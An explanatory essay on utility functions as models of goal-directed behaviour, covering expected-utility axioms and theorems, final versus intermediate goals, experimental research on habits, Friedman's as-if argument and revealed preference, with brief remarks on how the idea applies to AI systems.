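# Utility functions as a model of goal-directed behaviour in humans and AI systems

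## What a utility function is and what it takes to have one

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program, and the outcomes may be baskets of groceries, states of the world or whole histories. An agent that maximises a utility function chooses the available action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability. Economists use the idea to model shoppers and investors, philosophers use it to define rational choice, and AI researchers use it to reason about what a machine with goals would do. They disagree about how well it fits any of these agents.

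Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* traces the idea to gambling. In 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens took the fair price of a bet to be its average payoff, so that an even chance of three or seven shillings is worth five. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a dice game that has an infinite average payoff, though nobody sensible would pay much to play it. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that people weigh what money is worth to them rather than the amount. Most economists accepted his theory from the 1870s, then turned against it in the 1920s and 1930s, arguing that choices show which of two things a person prefers but not by how much. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived it in 1944 by deriving utilities from preferences between gambles, and Leonard Savage extended their work in 1954 to gambles with unknown odds. Their version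 dominated the economics of risk until at least the 1990s, although experimental evidence against it had been accumulating since the 1970s.

### From a ranking to a list of numbers

A utility function is built from an agent's preferences between pairs of options. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two conditions on these preferences. Completeness means that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C, so strict preferences cannot form a loop.

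With a finite number of options, these two conditions are all it takes. Suppose an agent prefers cake to a biscuit and a biscuit to nothing. Score each option by counting how many options on the list it is at least as good as, itself included. Cake gets 3, the biscuit 2 and nothing 1, and a higher score always goes with a preferred option. The same count works for any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list. (Infinite lists sometimes need a further condition.)

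Only the order of these numbers matters. Scores of 100, 0 and −8 represent the same agent just as well as 3, 2 and 1, and we can't conclude from either list that the agent likes cake much more than biscuits. Economists call a utility function of this kind ordinal.

If either condition fails, no list of numbers can represent the preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to the mountains, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers the mountains to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Home would need a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher number than the mountains, and the mountains a higher number than home, which is impossible.

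A utility function also can't represent an agent whose preferences have gaps, meaning pairs of options where the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Plausible gaps are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether anyone must be able to compare two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The answer depends partly on what a preference is. If it is a disposition to choose, preferences are automatically complete, since someone forced to choose will choose something. If it is a judgment that one option is better, a person may not have reached a judgment.

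### Adding chance

An ordinal function is not enough when the agent is unsure what its actions will bring about, because comparisons of average utility then depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose one coin toss yields an option with utility 2 or an option with utility 4, for an average of 3, and another yields an option with utility 0 or an option with utility 5, for an average of 2.5. The first toss has the higher average. But an ordinal function represents only the order of the options, so the best option could equally well have utility 10, and then the second toss has the higher average, at 5.

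To get numbers whose sizes mean something, von Neumann and Morgenstern looked at how an agent ranks lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L, with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

In one of Moscati's examples, a raffle ticket costs five euros and has one chance in 10,000 of winning a holiday in Greece. If the holiday has a utility of 60,000 and losing five euros has a utility of −7, the ticket has an expected utility of 60,000 × 0.0001 − 7 × 0.9999, or about −1. If keeping the money has a utility of 0, a maximiser of expected utility doesn't buy the ticket.

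Utilities can be derived from an agent's preferences between lotteries instead of being assumed. Suppose an agent prefers cake to a biscuit and a biscuit to nothing. We can give nothing a utility of 0 and cake a utility of 1. These two values are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale gives to the freezing and boiling points of water. The agent then chooses between a biscuit for certain and a gamble that yields cake with probability p and otherwise nothing. It takes the biscuit when p is tiny and the gamble when p is close to 1. If it is indifferent when p is 60%, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the biscuit, being exactly as good, also has a utility of 0.6. For an agent that is indifferent when p is 95%, the biscuit has a utility of 0.95.

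The method also works for outcomes beyond the two ends of the scale. If the agent is indifferent between cake for certain and a 50% chance of a box of pastries, with nothing otherwise, the box has a utility of 2, because half of 2 is 1, the utility of cake.

Suppose someone had picked other starting numbers, giving getting nothing a utility of 1 and cake a utility of 5. The biscuit's utility would then be 3.4, which is 60% of the way from 1 to 5. Both sets of numbers rank every lottery in the same way. But they don't show that the biscuit is "60% as good as cake", since 3.4 is 68% of 5. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. The relative sizes of gaps are the same on both utility scales, so the step from nothing to the biscuit is always one and a half times the step from the biscuit to cake.

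### The axioms and the theorem

The calibration seems circular because it assumed that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, which is what is in question. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the method as applying that principle backwards, from choices to utilities, and points out that it can fail. An agent might rank the biscuit between cake and nothing, yet prefer the biscuit to every gamble between the two, however good the odds. No value of p would produce indifference, so the method could not assign the biscuit a number.

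Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which conditions an agent's preferences must meet for the method to succeed. In the table, pA + (1−p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The letters can stand for outcomes or further lotteries.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
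| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | The ranking has no loops |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some p, pA + (1−p)C ~ B | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle |
| Independence | A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p above 0 | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged |

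The agent must also treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall odds. Some authors list this as a fifth axiom.

Continuity looks wrong to many people when one of the outcomes is terrible. Most are inclined to say that they wouldn't accept any chance of death for ten dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though doing so carries a tiny chance of death.

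Suppose an agent prefers cake to a biscuit. The independence axiom then requires it to prefer "cake on heads, tea on tails" to "biscuit on heads, tea on tails". The coin lands only one way, so the agent never gets both the biscuit and the tea, and it doesn't matter that they go well together. Even so, independence is the axiom people are best known for breaking, in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953.

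The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that preferences obey certain axioms if and only if they can be described as maximising some function. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

An agent's utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

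The biscuit example shows why this works. The agent is offered a coin toss that yields cake on heads and a biscuit on tails. Continuity means that some gamble is exactly as good as the biscuit, here a 60% chance of cake. Independence means that the agent doesn't mind if that gamble replaces the biscuit in the toss. The toss then yields cake half of the time and a 60% chance of cake the other half, which is an 80% chance of cake overall. Any lottery between these outcomes can be reduced in the same way to a single chance of cake. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher one.

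Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that this reveals little about what utility is. They said they had practically defined it as something that can legitimately be averaged.

### Savage's theorem

So far the odds have been given as part of the problem. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit isn't given the odds of bad weather and has to rely on her own beliefs. Savage's theorem covers cases like hers. He described an action as a list of outcomes, one for each state the world might be in. Walking without an umbrella, for example, means a comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Preferences between such actions can show what someone believes. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy six axioms, the agent maximises expected utility under exactly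 one set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

For Savage's proof to work, the agent has to rank a great many actions, including impossible ones such as a walk that is miserably wet whether or not it rains. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that some of his axioms are not plausible requirements of rationality and are included because the proof depends on them.

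### Pleasure, welfare, money and reward

The word "utility" is easy to misread because its meaning has changed. Until the early twentieth century, most writers took it to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists then came to treat preference as the basic concept and constructed the utility function to reflect it.

Two people can therefore have the same utility function and get very different amounts of pleasure from the same things. Suppose both are indifferent between a biscuit and a 60% chance of cake, with nothing otherwise. One may love cake and hate going without, while the other cares only slightly about any of the outcomes. Their preferences match, so the same numbers represent both. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't justify adding one person's utility to another's, or saying that the cake would do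 one of them more good than the other.

Utility also does not measure welfare. A mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children, or a soldier who accepts a painful death to save comrades, may be maximising a utility function that gives great weight to other people. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person whose abusive partner manipulates her into degrading herself. Her actions may fit her desires, above all her strong desire to please the partner, and still be bad for her. An outcome's high utility means that the agent wants it, but doesn't settle whether the agent ought to want it.

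Utility also differs from money. Someone with savings of $1,000 may refuse to stake them on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. Gabriel Cramer, a Swiss mathematician whose 1728 letter Moscati discusses, suggested that money might matter to people in proportion to its square root. By that rule, keeping the savings has a utility of about 31.6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so a maximiser with that utility function would refuse the gamble.

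When people discuss AI systems, they most often confuse a utility function with a reward function. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, engineers write or train a reward function that scores what the system does. The training algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The reward function shapes the system during training, and the finished system may run without it. Suppose engineers reward a robot for putting biscuits in a jar, and every jar in training happens to be red. The robot might learn to fill jars of any colour, or to fill red containers of any kind, and either behaviour would have earned the same reward in training. A utility function for the robot, if it has one, has to represent the preferences it ended up with. To find out which preferences those are, someone would have to test whether it puts biscuits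 in a blue jar or a red bucket.

### Three readings of the claim

People who say an agent "has a utility function" may be describing its behaviour, making a claim about its internal workings, or holding it to a standard.

On the behavioural reading, the agent chooses as if it were maximising a utility function, whatever happens inside it. This as-if claim is enough for many economists, who want the function to predict what people buy and take no view on whether anyone computes utilities. Even this reading needs some assumptions about what the agent believes. If a shopper takes an apple over a banana because she thinks the banana is wax, her choice is not evidence that she prefers apples to bananas.

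On the mechanistic reading, something in the agent corresponds to the utilities, something else corresponds to the probabilities, and the two combine to produce the choice. The philosopher David Lewis and others saw expected utility as a formal version of the common-sense view that people act on their desires and beliefs. A number could represent the strength of a desire without being in the head, just as 19 centimetres can be the length of a pencil that has no number in it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* allows that 23 separate, interacting factors might turn out to drive human motivation, but would still model them all with one function. Moscati is more doubtful, and considers it controversial both that the utility function captures desires and that the required sums are simple.

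As a standard for how agents should choose, expected utility theory can be correct even if nobody meets it. Someone may agree that a raffle ticket is a bad buy and buy it anyway, which would be evidence against the theory as a description of how people choose but not as a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats the theory as a standard and notes that classical economics often uses it as a description instead.

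The theorems connect these readings less than people often suppose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent with suitable preferences *can be represented* as maximising expected utility. Reading the utility function as a mechanism requires a further premise, that the function they constructed is the agent's real utility function, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this premise separately. Reading it as a standard requires the premise that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. The theorem doesn't establish either premise, though either may be true.

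The best reading may depend on what decision theory is being used for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers usually regard utilities as psychologically real, while economists usually regard them as mere representations of preference. He argues that the philosophers' view is better suited to describing how people choose, and the economists' view to guiding how they should choose. This conflicts with usual practice in both fields, since it is mostly economists who use the theory to describe people's choices.

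### Whose utility function?

Arguments about AI add another source of confusion, because they slide between agents. At least four claims are in play.

One claim is that a utility function models people's current preferences well enough to be useful. The model doesn't have to be exact, and the natural way to test the claim is to look at what people do, for instance whether their purchases are consistent enough to fit any utility function.

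Another question concerns AI systems that exist today or may exist soon. Developers train them in ways that have no close parallel in human life, so a finding about shoppers, whether positive or negative, doesn't carry over to them, and researchers have to test the systems directly.

A third claim is about AI systems much more capable than people, which don't yet exist to be tested. The case for it rests mainly on the argument that a competent agent must satisfy the axioms, because an agent that violates them exposes itself to avoidable losses. Someone who accepts that argument can still think that people and today's AI systems have inconsistent preferences, since the pressure to satisfy the axioms might be weak at human levels of ability and strong well above them.

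The last claim is about what a person would value after reflection, with more information and more time to think. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this coherent extrapolated volition. Maurice has no utility function over his three holidays because his preferences form a loop. If he saw his three answers side by side, he might decide that his fear of looking cowardly was silly and drop it, which would leave him with a ranking that has no loop. Or he might stand by all three answers. Nobody has carried out this process of reflection for people in general, so we don't know whether their values would end up consistent, or whether different people would end up with the *same* values. This matters to an AI developer who wants a system to serve human values, because a system that serves what Maurice wants today might book him a different holiday from one that serves what he would want on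 reflection.

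## How a final goal explains buying biscuits

Ruth is about to make tea and has no biscuits in the house. For her, tea with biscuits has a utility of 10 and tea without them a utility of 4. Walking to the shop and back takes 1 off either figure, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that the shop is open. If she goes, she ends up at 9 if it is open and at 3 if it is shut, so

EU(go) = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4.

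Staying at home gives her 4 for certain, so she goes.

Small changes in the situation can change her decision. If she finds a packet in the cupboard, she has biscuits either way and the walk would be wasted, so staying is worth 10 and going is worth 9. If she has no biscuits and the shop is open with probability p, going is worth 9p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 6p. This is more than 4, the value of staying, only when p is above one in six.

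| Ruth's situation | Going | Staying | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No biscuits, shop 90% likely to be open | 8.4 | 4 | Goes |
| Packet in the cupboard | 9 | 10 | Stays |
| No biscuits, shop 10% likely to be open | 3.6 | 4 | Stays |

Ruth's utility function covers four outcomes, tea with or without biscuits and with or without a walk. It does not include buying biscuits, which matters only because it can change which outcome she gets. When she is in an open shop and has no biscuits at home, buying a packet raises her utility from 3 to 9, a gain of 6. When she already has a packet at home, buying another adds nothing, although her tastes are the same.

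A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an intermediate goal is something it wants because of what it leads to. Many writers call these terminal and instrumental goals. An agent may give up a final goal when something else matters more. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Yudkowsky considers wanting to save a sister from pneumonia. He would let her die if saving her somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, but her survival would still be a final goal. Her survival counts in favour of any outcome that includes it, even if the loss of the Earth counts against that outcome by more. Giving her penicillin is an intermediate goal, because he would have no reason left to give it if he learned that it would kill her.

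Ruth's calculation went straight from actions to outcomes, without intermediate goals. Yudkowsky argues that intermediate goals save effort. An errand with six steps and ten options at each step allows a million sequences, and nobody compares them all. It is quicker to work backwards. Ruth needs to go to the shop to get biscuits, and she needs shoes to go to the shop, so she looks for her shoes. This shortcut works only if each step still leads to the next. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who needs to get into a car to drive to the supermarket would not rip off the door with a steam shovel, although that would get them in.

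### What the explanation predicts

If Ruth went out because she wanted biscuits with her tea, we can infer much of what she would have done in other circumstances. If she finds the shop shut, she should try another shop or a neighbour, provided that isn't too much trouble. If a friend arrives with a packet while she is putting on her coat, she should take the coat off again. And if she hears before leaving that the shop is shut, she should stay at home, even though she likes biscuits as much as ever. Yudkowsky describes someone about to drive to a supermarket for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's supply. Driving there would no longer get them chocolate, so they have no reason to get into the car or carry the keys. They put the keys back and order a chocolate pizza.

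A record of someone's movements alone doesn't support predictions like these. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay on what goals future AI systems might have, describes a rat that has learned to take three steps forward and press a lever for food. The experimenter then puts it six steps away from the lever. If the rat just repeats its movements, it will take three steps and paw the air. Anyone who expects the rat to walk all the way to the lever is treating it as an agent with a goal. A useful function isn't enough to justify treating something this way. The essay gives the example of a cactus, whose spines deter animals but grow just the same in a greenhouse, where there are no animals to deter.

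The predictions depend on what Ruth believes. If she hasn't heard that the shop is shut, she will walk there to buy biscuits, even though she can't get any. If she has heard and goes anyway, she may distrust the news, want the walk, or not be acting on a goal at all.

### Do people want only their own satisfaction?

Ruth may well want biscuits only for the pleasure of eating them. Psychological hedonism is the much stronger claim that nobody ever wants anything for its own sake except their own pleasure or satisfaction.

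Yudkowsky's reply depends on distinguishing the utilities of outcomes from the expected utilities of actions. Ruth's 10, 9, 4 and 3 are utilities. The 8.4 is the expected utility of going to the shop. No outcome has that utility, since the trip will lead to an outcome with a utility of either 9 or 3.

Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who says that a mother helps her son only because it makes her happy to believe he is well. This is a claim about outcomes, and it implies that she is indifferent between any two futures in which her state of mind is the same. But a mother may give her life to push her son out of the path of a truck, which won't make her happy. The philosopher answers that she must have felt the decision was important, or she wouldn't have made it. That is a claim about how highly she ranked the action. Something like it is true of every deliberate choice, selfish or not, so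 we can't infer from it which outcomes she wanted. Yudkowsky calls the switch a type error, a programmer's mistake of supplying one kind of data where the program needs another. He grants that the mother has to imagine her son alive in order to choose, but she is trying to bring about a living son, not more imagining.

This defeats one argument for psychological hedonism without refuting the view. A hedonist could say that the mother expected such terrible grief and guilt that she preferred to feel nothing. That is a claim about outcomes, and evidence could count for or against it. The most useful evidence comes from cases where someone could have the feeling without the fact that normally causes it. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than the real thing.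 Yudkowsky told him he would never take them. He wants there to be a real discovery *and* someone who enjoys it, and the pill supplies only the enjoyment. One person's report about a pill that doesn't exist is weak evidence, and a hedonist can reply that Yudkowsky is wrong about himself.

### Where the reasons stop

If we ask Ruth why she wants biscuits with her tea, she might say that she is hungry, that they taste good or that a friend is coming, and we can then ask why she cares about those things. David Hume described such a conversation in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man says he exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful. If we ask why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Aristotle had argued at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would never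 end and our desires would be empty. A circle of reasons is no better, because someone who eats only to work and works only to eat has no reason to do either.

On Hume's view, facts alone can't end the series. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) summarises him as holding that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. Ruth's belief that the shop is open leads her to go there only if she wants something from it.

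Even if every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, the chains may stop in different places. Aristotle thought there was one highest end, *eudaimonia*, usually translated as happiness or flourishing, though he allowed that people also choose pleasure and honour for their own sake. Yudkowsky lists art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among his own final values, and denies that any of them reduces to something else. He points out that to reduce them all to happiness, someone would have to show that happiness is the only consideration in every decision. It would not be enough to show that happiness plays a part in most decisions, or even that it is the most important consideration in every one.

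A utility function can accommodate either view. Biscuits add 6 to the utility of Ruth's tea. Perhaps the taste accounts for 3, relief from hunger for 2 and sharing them with her friend for 2, while concern for her health subtracts 1. She then has four final goals and one utility function, and the numbers determine how much of one goal she would give up for another. Adding the parts is a simplification, since biscuits may taste better in company. If her friend cancels, the biscuits add only 4 and going to the shop is worth 6.6. She still goes because her other reasons are strong enough.

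People can't always tell which of their goals are final. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime, and who may need a moment to realise that reducing crime is itself a means of protecting lives and happiness. The natural test is to ask whether the person would still want one goal if it no longer led to the next, although Yudkowsky warns that such questions can mislead.

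The same thing can also be both a final and an intermediate goal. When Yudkowsky takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he wants the pain to stop both for its own sake and so that he can keep working. Survival helps with almost any goal that lies in the future, as Bostrom observes, but people also seem to value it for itself.

Sometimes a means becomes an end. Suppose Ruth has come to enjoy the walk after years of fetching biscuits, so it now adds 1 to her utility instead of subtracting 1. With a packet already in the cupboard, going is worth 11 and staying is worth 10, so she goes. Her utility function has changed, but she is still acting on it. A neighbour watching her couldn't tell her apart from someone who walks to the shop out of habit and no longer wants anything from the trip.

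### When the explanation is false

Suppose instead that Ruth buys a packet every Tuesday, and four unopened packets are sitting in her cupboard. She used to buy biscuits in order to eat them, which explains how the routine began but not why she bought today's. People often describe themselves this way. In *The Effect of Gymnema Sylvestre on Motivation to Consume Sweet Foods*, an interview study, one participant put a regular cup of tea and biscuit down to "habit probably". Another ordered a blueberry muffin so reliably that colleagues remarked on it when the order changed. (Habit is not the only rival explanation, since a shopper may also just take the first packet that seems good enough.)

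Because people can be wrong about why they do things, psychologists prefer to test behaviour. They call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when the value of its result changes, or when the link between the act and the result changes. The value corresponds to the utilities in Ruth's calculation, and the link to the probabilities. If biscuits stop appealing to her, or if walking to the shop no longer gets her any, she should stay at home. A habit, by contrast, is a response that a familiar setting triggers regardless of what the result is now worth.

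*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard way of lowering a result's value, which comes from Adams and Dickinson's experiments on rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then either lets it eat its fill of pellets or makes it feel sick after eating them, and puts it back with the lever. Pressing now delivers nothing, so the rat has to rely on what it already knows about the lever. Moderately trained rats press less once they no longer want the pellets, but extensively trained rats keep pressing.

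### Stale popcorn

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, ran a version of this test on people. They gave 98 visitors to a campus cinema a box of popcorn each and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. About half the boxes held hour-old popcorn, and the rest held week-old popcorn. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a campus meeting room while watching music videos. Everyone rated the popcorn and reported how often they ate popcorn at the cinema. People with strong popcorn habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else.

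A second study put all 89 participants in the cinema and varied the hand they ate with. A handle on the box kept one hand occupied, so that some people had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use.

The table shows the effect of staleness, in percentage points, on the share of the box that people ate. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, and an asterisk marks those that are not statistically significant.

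| Condition | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cinema | −30 | −20 | −10* |
| Meeting room | −11* | −17 | −23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | −12* | −1* | +9* |
| Cinema, other hand | 0* | −6 | −13* |

Neal and colleagues report that in the cinema, people with strong habits ate about 63% of their box of popcorn, whether it was fresh or stale. In the meeting room, they ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. Eating with the non-dominant hand also seemed to disrupt the habit. The researchers think this is because people can't carry out an unfamiliar movement automatically, so they went back to controlling what they ate deliberately. The researchers also quizzed people about the trailers and found no sign that switching hands made them pay more attention to the popcorn.

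The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The first study's estimate of how staleness affected people with strong habits in the cinema is compatible with anything from a drop of about 23 points to a rise of 4, so it doesn't show that staleness made no difference. The claim depends on the contrast between conditions, which was only narrowly statistically significant in both studies (p = 0.043 and 0.029). The researchers also couldn't assign people strong or weak habits, so habitual popcorn eaters may have differed from the others in some other way.

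One such difference would save the goal-directed explanation. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that for regular popcorn eaters a film may feel incomplete without popcorn, so even stale popcorn serves one of their goals. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* argues more generally that people eat popcorn for the smell, the crunch and something to do as well as for the taste, and that spoiling one of these need not spoil the rest. For the same reason, Ruth still ran her errand after her friend cancelled. These suggestions are reasonable, but they also show how easily one can invent a final goal to fit whatever someone did. The wish for a complete cinema experience explains why the meeting room made a difference, but it doesn't as easily explain why the hand people used also did.

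### Trying to create a habit in the laboratory

If habits come from repetition, researchers should be able to produce a habit by having people repeat an action. De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time.

In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students cut their responses for that wrist by 74% on average and for the other by 2%. The extra practice made no significant difference. Results were similar with 72 people avoiding loud noises, and with 43 people earning pictures of coins, some of which then lost their value.

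The last two experiments, with 64 and 51 people, repeated a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, the only published study in which extra practice had produced habits in people. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, for one day or for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. In the first of these experiments, the three-day group had pressed the keys about 8,600 times on average, against 1,900 for the one-day group. Both groups still pressed less for the snack they had eaten, to about the same extent.

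De Wit and colleagues do not conclude that people have no habits. Participants in all five experiments made some responses for results they no longer wanted, and three days may be too short to form a habit. The researchers cite a diary study in which new habits took 66 days to form on average, ranging from 18 to 254.

Most later experiments have had similar results. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) broke the link between act and result instead. During training, pressing a key earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, pressing still paid 60% of the time but not pressing paid 90% of the time, so it was best to stop pressing. Participants had practised with one picture on the screen four times as much as with another. In the largest of three experiments, with 147 people,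 the rate of pressing fell from 91% to 40% for the heavily practised picture and from 91% to 38% for the other. Those who kept pressing tended to still think that pressing produced coins. They were pursuing a goal with a false belief, like Ruth walking to a shop that she doesn't know is shut.

Two other teams had repeated Tricomi's experiment and found that most of their participants, even after a single day, kept pressing for the snack they had eaten. They inferred that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that these people still wanted the snack. They ran the task on 107 students with money in place of food, then announced that one of the two rewards would now cost the students money. Again, three days of practice produced no more habit than one, but this time about two thirds of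 the students clearly changed their behaviour. Those who changed least tended to find the reward that now cost money less unpleasant, and the older data showed a similar pattern. The correlations were modest, between 0.2 and 0.32, so still wanting the reward probably explains only some of the persistence.

Habits do show up when people have to act fast. Oh and Collins (*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, 2025) had 92 people learn which keys to press at different points in a simple maze, with either 200 or 600 rounds of practice. Participants then learned a second set of rules that swapped some of the keys, and had to switch between the two sets. In roughly the first second and a half of each response, people with more practice slipped back into the old rules more often. Given another second, they mostly corrected themselves. The effect was less reliable when the researchers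 left out features of the task meant to stop people from concentrating too hard.

But pressing an outdated key in a hurry is different from pursuing something one no longer wants. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of just under 30 people the same six days of practice. They then made a reward worthless for one group and changed the correct responses for the other, giving both groups between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to react. The two tests produced different results. Ruth would make the first kind of mistake if she reached out of habit for the shelf where the biscuits used to be, but she might still have gone to the shop because she wanted biscuits with her tea.

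## The case that people choose as if they maximised utility

Many economists could accept everything psychologists have found about habits and still defend the as-if claim. Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for it in a 1953 essay on economic method. He argued that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it is about, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

One of his examples is a tree. If each leaf deliberately sought as much sunlight as it could get, given where its neighbours are, leaves would grow more densely on the south side of the tree than on the north, and less so if something shaded the south side. These predictions are right, even though leaves don't seek anything. His other example is an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the best angles and could do the sums very quickly. Nobody thinks he does the sums,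 but the formulas should predict his shots well, because he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't reach much the same result somehow. If asked how he does it, he may say that he just figures it out.

Friedman argued that firms behave as if they maximised profit. Their owners may set prices by "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but firms that happen to act like profit-maximisers will prosper, and the others will lose money until they close. In 1948, he and Savage had already proposed that individuals gamble and insure as if they compared expected utilities, in a paper that *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) discusses at length. To explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets, they suggested that the utility curve for wealth flattens over some ranges and steepens over others.

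The argument is weaker for shoppers than for firms or billiard players. A firm that sets its prices badly may go bankrupt, but bad choices rarely force a shopper out of the market. We can also identify an expert billiard player by counting the balls he pots, and we have no similar measure of how well someone shops. Friedman and Savage also argued in 1952 that the axioms of expected utility are so appealing that few people would deliberately violate them. Starmer replies that this is evidence about which principles people accept, not about what they do. It supports the as-if claim only if people rarely break principles they accept. One way to show that is with a theory of how the mind works, but the as-if approach was supposed to make such a theory unnecessary.

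Friedman thought that an as-if theory works only in some cases, and that economists had to find out which ones. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, is accurate for a ball dropped from a roof but useless for a feather.

### Inferring preferences from purchases

If a theory only has to predict choices, economists might build it from choices alone. Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938, complaining that even up-to-date theories of demand showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". His main rule was that someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second should never buy the second when she could have afforded the first. His proposal grew into the programme economists call revealed preference. *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati, 2019) argues that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. It disputes the common view, which stems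 from revealed preference, that the young Samuelson was a behaviourist who wanted to abolish utility.

Samuelson's rule compares baskets two at a time, so it can miss longer loops like Maurice's. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, covers loops of any length. It uses two relations between baskets:

- A shopper *reveals a preference* for basket x over basket y if she buys x when y costs the same or less.
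- She reveals a *strict* preference if she buys x when y costs less. She could have had y and something extra, so if she always wants a little more of something, she must like x better.

GARP forbids any chain in which a shopper reveals a preference for the first basket over the second, the second over the third and so on to the last, and then a strict preference for the last over the first. It is essential to assume that she always wants a little more, because otherwise any purchases would fit a shopper who is indifferent between everything, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

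A shopper has 10 to spend on each of two trips. On the first, biscuits cost 1 and apples cost 2, and she buys 2 biscuits and 4 apples. On the second, biscuits cost 2 and apples cost 1, and she buys 4 biscuits and 2 apples. The table shows the cost of each basket at each trip's prices.

| Basket | First trip | Second trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 biscuits and 4 apples | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| 4 biscuits and 2 apples | 8 | 10 (bought) |

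On each trip, she could have bought the other trip's basket for less. A utility function that always rises with more of both goods would have to rank the apple-heavy basket higher to fit her first purchase and lower to fit her second, so no such function can fit both.

Another shopper faces the same prices and buys 4 biscuits and 3 apples on the first trip and 3 biscuits and 4 apples on the second. Each time, the other basket would have cost 11, which is more than she had. We can't tell from her purchases which basket she prefers, so they pass GARP.

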